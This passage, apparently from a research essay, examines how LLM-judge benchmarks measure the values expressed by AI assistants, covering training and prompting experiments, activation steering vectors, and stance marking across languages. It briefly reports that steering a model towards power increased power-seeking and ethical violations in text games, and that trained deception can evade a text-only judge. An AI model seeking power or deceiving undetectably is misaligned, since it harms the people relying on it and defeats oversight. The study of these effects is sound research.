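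The consistency score doesn't depend on the benchmark's separate prompt for identifying values, which doesn't distinguish endorsement from mention.

### Whether scores register a known change

A valid score should change when the thing it measures changes. Researchers can test this by trying to give a model a value and checking whether its score for that value rises. Arora and colleagues did this for 15 values and eight open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They collected pairs of responses in which only one expressed the chosen value, and trained a separate copy of each model to prefer that response. They also tried a prompt that told the model to express the value explicitly, and tried combining this prompt with the training.

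The models then responded to 6,360 requests from IssueBench on political topics. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the judge found the chosen value, averaged over all 15 values.

| Model | No change | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2, base** | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| **Mistral Nemo, base** | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| **OLMo 2, instruction-trained** | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
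| **Mistral Nemo, instruction-trained** | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

The measure clearly detects a change in what models write. For the instruction-trained models, however, nearly all of the increase in the score came from telling them to express the value, so those responses are poor evidence of what the assistant itself favours.

Training alone barely changed the scores of the instruction-trained models. It may not have given them the value, or it may have done so and the judge missed it. An independent measure of behaviour could help to decide between these explanations. Training and prompting together made models refuse harmful requests more often when the value was empathy, honesty or legality, and less often when it was violence or deception. But this result doesn't show what training did on its own.

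The test is also partly circular, because the same small Mistral model selected the training data and judged the results. If it mistakes discussions of justice for endorsements of it, which its prompt does nothing to prevent, then models trained on that data would learn to discuss justice, and the judge would count this as success. Changing the training method made little difference to the scores, with an average correlation of 0.95, but this consistency can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

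The choice of topics probably affects the score too. The judge found justice in about half of the responses from models trained and prompted to express it, even at the weakest training setting, although the training set had only 3,590 examples for justice. Curiosity had 15,758 examples, but the judge never found it in more than about a quarter of responses. Political topics naturally involve justice, so a judge that counts mentions will find it often.

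Some values may also be hard to detect from a text alone. The judge rarely found deception in the output of the models trained to express it. Safety training may have prevented them from deceiving, but a successful deception also contains no wording that reveals it. To detect it, a coder would need to compare the answer with the facts, which stance theory doesn't provide.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, changed models more directly, by altering their internal activity while they wrote. The researchers first collected responses to 26,334 queries related to Schwartz's values. GPT-4o mini divided the responses into those that expressed a given value and those that did not. The researchers then averaged the model's internal activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

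value vector = average activity when the value is expressed − average activity when it is not

To steer the model towards the value, they added a multiple of this vector to its activity at every word or word fragment. They made one set of vectors from ordinary responses, which they call intrinsic, and another from responses to prompts that told the model to prioritise the value.

On a six-point questionnaire in English, the intrinsic vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by an average of 1.86 points and the prompted vectors by 2.44. When the model answered the questionnaire in free text, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10, the increases were 1.03 and 1.12, much smaller relative to the scale. The free-text scores may be less sensitive, or some may already have been close to the maximum.

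The judge rated the responses on a five-point scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", which is better than only recording whether a value is present. It was also prompted to consider intentions and actions, not just phrases such as "I value". But the scale had no label for a value that a response only reports. A careful judge could call such a response neutral, although it wasn't prompted to. On 300 items, the judge agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time, and the three annotators agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.75). Since the prompt didn't cover reported values, these figures are weak evidence of how well the judge handled them.

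The best evidence that the vectors capture more than wording comes from a test outside the original measure, in which Han and colleagues had a steered model play text-based games that record unethical choices. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. This suggests that the judge's labels helped identify something that affects a model's choices as well as its prose. However, the test covered only two values, and deliberately changing a model's score is easier than detecting a small natural difference between two assistants.

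Han and colleagues also show why a prompt is a poor way to create a known change in values. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. Steering along that direction made models better at following instructions unrelated to values, such as using the correct grammatical gender in a translation. A prompt about tradition therefore seems to make a model more obedient in general, as well as making it emphasise tradition. The prompted vectors also favoured obvious value words, such as "success" for achievement, while the intrinsic vectors favoured a wider vocabulary, so a measure based on value words would exaggerate the effect of a prompt.

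### Languages that mark stance differently

Stance can be easier to recognise in some languages than in others. German can mark reported speech through the form of the verb:

> Dein Vater sagt, die Tradition sei wichtig. Sie müsse erhalten bleiben.

In English, this is "Your father says that tradition is important. It must be preserved." The German form "müsse" shows that the second sentence still reports the father's view, but the English "must" could easily be the assistant's own opinion. A judge working from the translation might therefore record an endorsement that isn't in the original.

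In Turkish, the ending "-miş" can show that a speaker has heard something from others. "Ekmek güzelmiş" can mean either that the bread is said to be good or that the speaker has just discovered how good it is. The speaker endorses the evaluation only in the second case. A coding manual for Turkish would need a rule for this ending, which a manual translated from English wouldn't have.

Han and colleagues found that vectors from English responses also raised Qwen2.5-7B's free-text scores in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The increases were between 0.78 and 1.27 points, similar to the increase in English. The results were worse for a smaller model, whose questionnaire scores in Korean fell. The larger model's results suggest that judges can recognise the same values in several languages, but they don't show that judges can distinguish a reported value from an endorsed one in each language.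 Anthropic's comparison of Claude's values in 20 languages depends on a similar assumption, so researchers should measure a judge's errors separately for each language.

### Intuition in the manual

Critics could object that stance theory only moves intuition from the coders to the coding manual. The manual's author still has to decide whether a recommendation counts as an endorsement and whether to include invoked attitude. The theories don't settle these questions, and they sometimes conflict, as Hyland's model and appraisal theory do about "I'm convinced". If every coder follows the same manual, their agreement may only reflect its author's intuitions.

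A manual does contain judgements, but other people can inspect written judgements much more easily than ones that exist only in a coder's head. Anyone who reads the prompt in *VAL-Bench* can see that it counts a mention as support. The prompt also has the judge record separately whether an answer acknowledges a value and whether it demonstrates that value, so another researcher could recount the results under a stricter rule. In the guide that Arora and colleagues gave their annotators, one example of honesty is a text that mentions the assistant's limitations. A reader can see that, under this rule, an assistant that adds a disclaimer to every answer could seem exceptionally honest.

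Researchers can also test written rules by changing them one at a time. Suppose assistant A endorses tradition in 12% of its answers and assistant B in 9%, but counting invoked attitude too raises the figures to 15% and 21%. The ranking then depends on a rule that reasonable people disagree about, and the researchers should report both results. If A stays ahead under every reasonable rule, the manual author's intuitions matter much less to the ranking.

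A harder test is whether the scores predict what assistants choose when a request leaves the choice open. Researchers could code the same answers with a stance-based manual and with a simple instruction to list the values, then check which set of scores predicts those choices better. The prediction won't be perfect, since VALDI found that models often give advice that doesn't match the values they state. But if the stance-based scores did no better, the manual's extra distinctions would have added work without making the scores a better guide to what assistants favour.
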